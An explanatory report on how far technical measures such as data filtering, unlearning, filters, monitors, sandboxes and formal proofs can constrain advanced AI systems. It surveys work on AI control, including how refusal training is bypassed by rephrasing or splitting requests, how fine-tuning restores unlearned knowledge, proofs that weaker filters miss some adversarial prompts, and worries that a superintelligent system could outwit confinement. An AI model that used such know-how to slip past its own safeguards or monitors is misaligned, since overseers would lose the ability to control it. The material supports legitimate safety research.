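# Limits of technical measures for constraining the capabilities of advanced AI systems

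## What does it mean to limit an AI system?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of the same skills would help a person break into a network or make a weapon, so developers use technical measures, which are engineering tools that limit a system's abilities or its effects. They filter the data a model learns from, test it for dangerous abilities, monitor its work, block some requests and run it inside isolated computing environments.

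People who work on AI safety disagree about how much technical measures limit a powerful system by themselves, and how much they only help people who have already decided to hold it back. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes a case from that year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a new model and could not rule out that it would help someone create a biological weapon. All three responded with stronger security, tighter controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. The tests did not require these measures; people at each company chose them. They could also have chosen restraint, meaning a decision not to train, use or release a system, or to do so later.

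### From training data to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into six stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet. In data filtering, they remove duplicates and junk, and can also remove material they don't want the model to learn, such as certain virology papers. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. The result, a base model, has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

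Post-training turns the model into something people can use. Human raters score its answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer. In mathematics and programming, the reward can instead be based on a computer's check of the answer. Developers also teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and they write attacks against it and train it to withstand them. Sometimes they try unlearning, which is training that suppresses a skill the model already has. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Capability evaluations, which test whether a model can perform a given (often dangerous) task, mostly happen during post-training, before deployment.

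Next, the developer builds a system around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content processing. An agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, also needs software that gives it memory, a browser and other tools. At this stage the developer can add filters, monitors and sandboxes (isolated environments that keep a model's actions from reaching other computers) to the system without changing the model's weights.

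A company may deploy a system internally, using it for its own coding and research, where outsiders see little of it, or externally, offering it to customers through an app or a programming interface. A filter built for the public product does not cover internal use unless the company installs it there too. A developer can also publish the model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. In the last stage, the developer monitors the system in use and updates it.

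### Capability and power

Suppose a model can find a flaw in a web server's software and write a program that exploits it. If the model runs on a machine with no network connection and can only output text to a chat window, someone else has to copy the program out and use it. If the same model, with the same weights, has internet access, a command line, the password to a company's cloud account and a night to work, it can probe real servers, rent more machines and act before anyone has read its output.

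Its capability, meaning what it can do when someone prompts it well, equips it and gets its best effort, is the same in both cases. Its power has grown enormously, because what a system can bring about in the world depends on access, tools, money and permissions as well as capability. The distinction is a little blurry because tools also make a model better at many tasks, so a model may well show more ability in a test that includes a browser than in one that doesn't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*.

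The difference between a system's skills and its access matters because each has to be limited in a different way. An administrator can revoke a password in a minute, but removing a model's skill at finding software flaws means changing what it learned, and the developer loses something customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with coding, since strong programming ability is useful for both ordinary software work and cyberattacks. Cutting access also makes a system less useful, and it never removes the system's power entirely. A system on an isolated machine still affects the world through the people who read its answers and act on them, and there is little reason to run it if nobody reads them.

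### Five jobs for a tool

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, classifies protections. The first is capability limitation, which means preventing a model from having knowledge or abilities that could enable harm. The others are behavioural alignment (training the model to act well), detection and intervention, access control, and measures that support the wider ecosystem. The list does not include testing for dangerous abilities, which the Forum covers in a separate report as a set of procedures for determining whether a model has capabilities that could raise the risk of severe harm.

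When discussing limits, it helps to sort the tools more simply, by whether they remove an ability, measure it, monitor its use, block its use, or confine the system that has it.

| Job | Typical tools | What it leaves untouched | Who must act for it to have any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an ability | Data filtering, unlearning | The model's other abilities; information that a user or a web search supplies later; other companies' models | The developer, during training, at some cost in useful skills |
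| Measure an ability | Capability evaluations | Everything: the model is the same after the test as before | Someone with authority to delay, change or cancel the project because of the result |
| Watch its use | Monitors of user requests, of reasoning text and of internal computations | The ability, and any harm that is complete before a response comes | A person or program that receives the alert and can stop the task or close the account |
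| Block its use | Training to refuse, filters on requests and answers | The underlying ability, which is available again to anyone who gets past the block | The developer or deployer, who must keep the block running and repair it; with published weights, whoever downloads the model |
| Confine the system | Sandboxes, withheld passwords and permissions | The ability, and influence through any channel that stays open | The operator, who must keep access narrow even when wider access would speed up the work |

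Refusal training changes a model's weights, as unlearning does, but this report groups it with filters because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Users can sometimes still reach that knowledge by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that look innocent.

All five jobs need a human decision, but at quite different times. With data filtering, the developer decides once, before training, and the decision is largely final for that model. With a sandbox, somebody has to decide again each time an engineer asks for another permission. With an evaluation, the decision comes after training, when the company has already paid for the model and wants to use it.

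Developers layer the tools so that one may catch what another misses, a strategy they call defence-in-depth. A layered system can survive the failure of a single filter, but it offers less protection if a company removes a layer or never installs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly advises policymakers that effective safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, because adoption and implementation vary across developers and settings.

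### What a system can do and what it wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an influential version of these distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), before most of the present tools existed. He divided the ways of controlling AI far beyond human ability into capability control, which restricts what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Motivation selection could involve specifying the system's values directly or, as *Superintelligence 14* explains in a reading-group guide to the book, starting with a creature that has good motives and making it smarter.

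An earlier guide in the same series, *Superintelligence 13*, sets out Bostrom's main methods of capability control:

- Boxing minimises contact between the system and the outside world.
- Stunting limits its abilities, perhaps by restricting its information.
- Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays.
- Tripwires test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a boundary.

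Sandboxes descend fairly directly from boxing, and data filtering resembles stunting. Bostrom's term "capability control" covers both stunting, which reduces a system's capabilities, and boxing, which limits its power without reducing its abilities.

Bostrom regarded capability control as a supplement. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explained why simply keeping a dangerous AI off the internet might not be enough. Confinement would require humans to outwit a superhuman intelligence, and they saw no reason to be confident that humans would succeed. It might also only delay the danger, because other teams would probably be close behind the first and might be less careful, particularly if governments were racing each other. They still thought confinement could be useful as an extra precaution during development.

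The worry about being outwitted is stronger the further a system surpasses the people guarding it. The worry about other teams applies at any level of ability, because even a perfect box around one company's model doesn't constrain another company's. In his account of the book for IEET, a technology think tank, John Danaher stresses that either kind of control has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

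*Superintelligence 13* compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution but doesn't solve the problem. It also raises the possibility that this view is too pessimistic. A constrained system might be nearly as useful as an unconstrained one that shared its makers' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable position. If so, the extra time could be very valuable.

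### Safety progress, risk evaluation, capability restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on this subject in a personal capacity, separates the tools from the decision to hold back. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) starts with a simplified case in which a single developer must keep its capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far) within its safety range (the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely).

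Three factors bear on whether it succeeds. Safety progress widens the range, through better control of a system's motives or tighter limits on its options for misbehaving. Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range lie, and forecasts where the next step would put them. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or stop development when going on would carry the frontier out of the range. (Carlsmith uses "capability" loosely here, for a system's abilities together with the options people give it, so his capability restraint covers power too.)

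Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition through a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The party needs a flashlight to find the slime, a heat-lamp to melt it safely, and the ability to stand still until it has melted. In these terms, capability evaluations correspond to the flashlight, and blocking and confinement to the lamp. Carlsmith's examples of standing still are mostly things that people and institutions do: caution by a single company, agreements that each side can verify, government enforcement, and limits on the computing power, money or talent available to a project.

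In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by a single developer from restraint by several actors. Without anyone else's agreement, a developer can "burn a lead", using its head start over competitors for safety work, or drop out of the race and accept falling behind. But burning a lead gives it only as much time as it is ahead, and if it drops out, the companies still in the race continue to pose the risk. Collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of an agreement or an outside authority, addresses that problem but creates others. Carlsmith worries especially that enforcing it across countries would concentrate power.

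He also thinks people exaggerate how hopeless the incentives are. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, rushing looks better, because the risk is lower and the winner shapes whatever world survives. If the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country may well prefer to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do what the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by rushing whatever the other does. The case for optimism fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side may rush regardless.

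### Thermometers and thermostats

Some tools for limiting AI only measure a system, as a thermometer measures the temperature of a room, while others also act on what they measure, as a thermostat does. A thermostat can keep a room from overheating because it connects a sensor to a set temperature and a boiler switch, so the heating goes off even if nobody is home.

A capability evaluation on its own only measures what an AI system can do. Bostrom's tripwire also constrains the system, because it is a test with a shutdown attached. Many techniques between these two can do either, depending on how their results are used. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, constrains an agent if it halts the agent mid-task, but not if it only adds a line to a log for an engineer to read later. Data filtering fits this distinction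 badly because it limits the capabilities a model acquires in training, rather than responding to a measurement.

A developer can switch off a filter that automatically rejects requests, but a customer cannot. The same tool may therefore limit users without limiting the company that runs it. Developers have tried to limit themselves in advance with if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated protections or pause once a model reaches a stated capability. The Frontier Model Forum describes company frameworks with thresholds of this kind.

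On one view, technical measures can inform and support restraint but cannot produce it by themselves. The company that runs the tests also interprets them, decides how tightly to limit the system, and falls behind competitors if it waits. On this view, a dependable limit requires an external check that the developer cannot waive alone, such as a law, a binding audit or a cap on computing power.

The other answer is that technical tools can do much more. If a model never learned a dangerous skill, it doesn't gain that skill when the company's leaders change their minds. A sound sandbox contains an agent even when its operator isn't watching, and several imperfect filters together may stop most attempted misuse. On this view, external checks also have weaknesses, including their reliance on many of the same tests.

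Carlsmith doesn't fit neatly on either side. He wants the world to "build the brakes", but he disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to largely abandon technical work and campaign for restraint. The two answers lead to different expectations. If the tools limit AI by themselves, they should hold against a capable system or a determined attacker, and also when their owner would profit from loosening them. If they mostly provide information, we should find cases where a test or monitor gave a clear warning and the work continued as before.

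## Can anyone prove that an AI system will stay within limits?

The most dependable technical measure would be a mathematical proof, completed before a system runs, that it will never do certain things. Engineers have such proofs for some ordinary software. Several theorems limit what can be proved about AI systems, but they don't rule out all such proofs. Nor do they show that safe advanced AI is mathematically impossible, as popular summaries of the best-known theorem suggested. There are ways around the theorems, though most have substantial drawbacks.

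### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A perfect checker would take any program and its input and correctly determine whether the program will finish. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that hasn't finished yet may still do so. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps and then halts.

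Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The program would loop forever if the prediction was "halts" and halt if it was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. Many individual cases may still be easy. For example, a program that only prints one line obviously halts.

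### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to containment. They imagine a superintelligent machine that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and a perfect control strategy that lets R run if and only if it will not harm humans. The strategy needs a function, `harm(R, D)`, that always returns the right answer. Anyone who had that function could also solve the halting problem. Take any program T with any input I, and write:

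```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I          # in isolation, so T itself hurts nobody
    harm_humans()       # the program gets here only if T halts

halts(T, I):
    return harm(halt_harm, (T, I))
```

The harmful line runs if and only if T halts, so `harm` returns true if T halts and false if it doesn't. We could therefore use `harm` to determine whether T halts on input I. Turing showed that no program can do this for every T and I, and the other lines are trivial to write, so `harm` cannot exist.

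This theorem is about all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful operation available. Containing the machine would then require predicting the behavior of arbitrary programs.

The program that defeats the checker contains the line `harm_humans()`. A cautious checker could reject every program containing that line, without working out whether the line ever runs. It would wrongly reject the cases where T runs forever, but nobody would get hurt. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly concede that approximate solutions are possible if a small error rate is acceptable. They also point out that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are reasonably confident that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence extends to superintelligence,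 but accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, including whether they cause harm. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Whether two programs halt on exactly the same inputs is undecidable, and so is whether a program always behaves as its makers intend. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can settle by counting. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof of Rice's theorem.

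### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge answered Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects that nobody needs to check arbitrary programs. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, although Rice's theorem applies to operating systems as much as to AI, engineers have written a particular operating system so that its code is easy to check, and have proved that it correctly implements its design.

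CSER also rejects the added assumption. Designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can in principle simulate any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. People have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argue that formal verification (proving that a program meets a precise description of what it should do) works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. A superintelligence would take in the state of the world and work on problems like epidemics or climate change, and they think such restrictions would make it useless for that work. This is a serious worry, but it is about the system's size and open-endedness, and the halting problem adds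 little to it. CSER is right about the logic, and it also accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to foresee.

### What a cautious guard costs

Blocking every output would stop all the forbidden ones, but a perfect guard must also let every permitted output through. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a language model that can produce any finite string of text, and a policy that forbids some of those strings. They show that a perfect guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, every guard that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The same is true when the guard is a second language model.

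A guard could be wrong about infinitely many strings and still make very few mistakes in a year of ordinary use, because the count covers all possible strings and almost none of them will ever come up. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem puts no lower bound on the average error.

Amer and colleagues also describe policies that a guard can enforce exactly. One is a fixed list of banned phrases. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that looked for a fixed set of secrets leaked none of them in 15,000 attacks. Another is a list of forbidden actions, provided that a monitor sees each action of a running program and can stop it before it happens. For example, it may be impossible to predict whether an agent's code will ever delete a customer database, but it is easy to block the delete command if all such commands pass through one place.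 Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling actions at the boundary of a system over judging text in advance, which supports the use of sandboxes and narrow permissions.

The rule has to name the action, though, as in "do not delete this database" rather than "do no harm." A guard for a vaguely worded rule can still be cautious, but Amer and colleagues point out that caution creates safety risks of its own, because the blocked outputs may include a warning or remedy that somebody needed. A filter that blocks everything about dangerous viruses would also block a correct warning about a contaminated vaccine.

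### A guard weaker than the model

Even where a perfect guard exists, it may take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that read a user's prompt and decide whether to pass it on. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a fast way to generate adversarial prompts that can draw harmful output from it, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

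The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but require a set, fairly large amount of computation to solve. Nobody has proved that they exist, but the assumption is standard, and cryptographers have proposed several kinds based on different hard problems.

This means that a filter weaker than the model it guards cannot detect some attacks, however well the developer trains the filter. Most filters are much weaker because they run on every request, and a large one would add delay and expense. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the work, that Meta's filter model Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, or weights, far fewer than models such as GPT-5. They conclude that a filter without access to the model's internals cannot guarantee safety using much less computing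 than the model. A developer could make the filter as powerful as the model, but would then need some reason to trust the filter.

Output filters have more information than prompt filters because they see both the prompt and the reply. Ball and colleagues show in a second theorem that these can also fail, even when they run for longer than the model. The theorem applies where the harm lies in long-term consequences that nobody can compute quickly, such as those of a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain groups of customers. They agree that an output filter is trivial to build where harmful text is easy to recognise.

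Both theorems show that some model defeats the filters, but not that any commercial model does, or how often real filters fail. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in the proof behaves in a contrived way. They reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and that a filter imposed from outside has to work for whatever model it is applied to. An outside auditor who cannot inspect a model faces the same problem, so they argue that auditors should have access to the weights. The theorems don't rule out a guard that reads the model's internal computations.

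### Systems built so that someone can check them

Instead of checking a finished AI, a developer could build one from parts with known properties. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest starting with a few components and operations that provably have a desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They also want every system to halt after a limited number of steps. (The journal version has the bolder title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).)

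A standard neural network already meets the halting requirement, because each pass through it takes a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in theory try all 2^L possible inputs and judge every output, so whether the network stays within limits is decidable. But a prompt of 125 characters is about 1,000 bits, which gives roughly 10^301 possible inputs, far more than any computer could ever try.

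Melo and colleagues propose a less demanding method: run a judge function on each output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless dummy answer. The guarantee then depends on how reliable the judge is, and they say defining it is the main practical difficulty. An agent that calls a model repeatedly may also never stop, even though each call does. Capping the number of steps fixes this but limits how long the agent can work.

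Gumbau Mezquita replies that the problem remains even if machines are finite. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible but can take an impractical amount of computing. Checking a property across all finite systems is again undecidable. If a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether a property that holds today will still hold after the next change. If a second AI is put in charge of the first, the second also has to be verified.

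These theorems, too, are about every possible system and every possible change. An operator can refuse any modification that does not come with its own proof, but will then reject some harmless improvements. Gumbau Mezquita counts measures like this as sacrifices of generality or speed, which seems fair. How large the sacrifices look also depends on the definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible, but they define "safety" as never making a false claim.

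### Guaranteed safe AI

The real obstacles to proving that a large neural network will stay within limits, then, are its size and the lack of a definition of harm. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, points out in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the task easier, but the conclusions would then be about a different system.

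*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed plan for getting guarantees anyway, which has three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. A verifier produces a proof that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. The network can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs one at a time.

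The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than absolute, and it can allow for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe according to the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, so guarantees of this kind are much easier to get for short tasks.

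The specification is harder. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but developers would then have to extract the AI's beliefs from a black box. They could also use a measurable proxy for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

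Their more convincing examples are narrower, such as translating a program from one language to another with a proof that it still does the same thing, or building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

### Proofs about models of the world

Critics accept that proofs work for software but doubt that they will reach much further. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified that certain bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land successfully. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone must still show that the world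 model matches the world.

Dickson argues that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence is safe for humans would require simulating a whole body over years. Researchers were far from this in 2022, when they managed to simulate 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A reader objected in a comment on Dickson's post that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose checking for particular pathogens, which is far easier. That's true, but a machine that blocks known pathogens may still make a new one.

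Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the plan, which she co-authored. She argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't specify the exact temperature, but if the prediction is right, it may be all that a safety proof needs. A monitor can also compare events with the model's predictions while the system runs, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they don't match.

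This answer works well for temperatures, and for cars and power stations in a reasonably controlled setting. It's much weaker where the danger depends on how people respond to the AI. A commenter on the Alignment Forum asked how anyone would write a model of human psychology that is cautious enough to be reliable but still useful, or specify that an AI must not exploit human weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting it exactly. But if the range includes everything a persuasive system might talk someone into, hardly any conversation could be proved safe.

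Progress in AI helps with only part of the problem of proving that an AI system will stay within limits. Dickson expected it to help with theorem proving, and AI systems have since become very good at writing computer-checked proofs. But his doubts were about modelling the world and specifying harm, where there is no agreed statement for an AI system to prove.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and another co-author of the plan, proposes in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Inspectors would then have to verify that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with the same circuits and code and no hidden back door, a problem that Dickson raises. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its own secret keys. Dickson thinks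 that only continuous physical inspection, with access to the hardware and source code, would be enough, and he doubts that frontier developers would agree to it.

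## Can a dangerous ability be kept out of a model?

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will stay within limits, but a developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of it. A model that can't help design a pathogen won't do so for a clever attacker or a careless employee. Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject, or they can train a finished model to unlearn it. Filtering has worked well for specialised facts, at least in fairly small models, but unlearning is easy to reverse. The best-documented attempt to remove hacking skill from a strong programming model had only a modest effect.

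### Filtering the training data

A training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers use a program to score each document for harmful content and drop those that score above some threshold. They usually replace the dropped documents with harmless ones to keep the amount of training text the same. To measure the filter's effect, they train a second model on the unfiltered data and compare the two models on the forbidden subject and on other subjects.

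*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough public experiments of this kind. Researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford aimed to produce models with very little knowledge of biological threats. They used related but harmless biology as a stand-in for the dangerous material.

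Their filter had two stages. The first searched documents for technical terms on a blocklist. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in the training set. The rest went to a small language model that the team had trained to distinguish threat-related biology from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

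The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual test, WMDP-Bio, is a set of four-option questions on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they also hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

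Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The model's score on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless subjects. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so this is weak evidence about models that know a lot about these weapons.

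Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in tests but filter real training data poorly. Of the six ways they tried to detect harmful documents, the most accurate was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, but they measured accuracy on documents that a language model had written for the test. When they added this kind of classifier as a second stage on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data answered the harmful questions slightly better than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. An overly aggressive filter also made the model worse at harmless subjects, mainly ordinary chemistry and biology.

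### Unlearning and retraining

A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after months of pretraining can't fix it without training again. Unlearning takes much less computation because it starts with the finished model. The developer collects one set of texts containing the knowledge to remove and another containing knowledge to keep. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to make a text more probable. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts them to make the first set of texts less probable, while further ordinary training on the second set protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

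A more elaborate method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, which disrupts the later steps of the computation. The training is also meant to leave activity on harmless text unchanged.

If people only ask the model questions, unlearning can work about as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. The two approaches differ much more when somebody fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Outside researchers have repeatedly undone unlearning and similar safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Circuit breaking quickly failed even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which taught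 it nothing about biological threats.

If a model recovers knowledge without seeing it again, it presumably never lost that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that found fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

A model trained on filtered data has no such hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology, over ten times as much as the unlearning methods withstood. That's a large improvement, but the attack was still small. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the models' original training. A well-funded group could do much more. Filtering makes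 the missing knowledge harder to restore, but the experiment doesn't establish how hard that would be for a frontier model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training the models on false biology documents written by a language model. This gave little extra protection and often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the test questions.

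*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suggests that developers can make a missing ability even harder to restore by combining filtering with unlearning during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi trained models on a filtered dataset and, at intervals, used gradient ascent to push them away from the unwanted subject, with medical papers as the stand-in. For a model of one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved in larger models.

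Ordinary filtering may also work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones. This is encouraging because larger models could have made better use of whatever the filter missed. But the result may not hold for frontier models, which can be more than a thousand times larger and also learn from an enormous amount of practice after pretraining.

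### When somebody supplies the missing facts

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned during training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could find such papers itself.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could also find the papers, so the model may not add much. This argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring if the task is to combine fifty papers into a working plan, because a filtered model keeps its general ability to read, compare and reason.

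Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts how the model processes text on the subject, wherever that text comes from. Combining it with filtering protected the model against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage.

A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from a filtered model's ability to use facts supplied to it. The company could let approved virologists connect the model to a specialised database and refuse that access to everyone else. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They found that the developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently, although it would still be expensive for an outsider. This kind of filtering limits most users, but the developer can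 restore the ability whenever it wants.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to reduce a dangerous skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a frontier-size model. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is a version of the July model Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

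According to a summary by the computer scientist Andreas Maier (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), the company Moonshot noticed that its model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public release, it removed the security material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

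It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code it chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the predecessor, Kimi K3.

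If the security material had not been removed, the score would have risen by 57 points in about three months. Removing it reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or one-sixth, which is roughly two weeks of progress at that pace. This crude calculation may understate the filter's effect, because gains usually get harder near the top of a scale, and the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the filtered model was far better at writing exploits than the unfiltered model that Moonshot had released in the summer.

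Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis help explain why. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports these results:

| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long tasks on a computer's command line | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business programs | 58% | 73% |
| Cyber Index | Cybersecurity skill | 41% | 64% |
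| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult questions from many academic fields | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23% | 25% |

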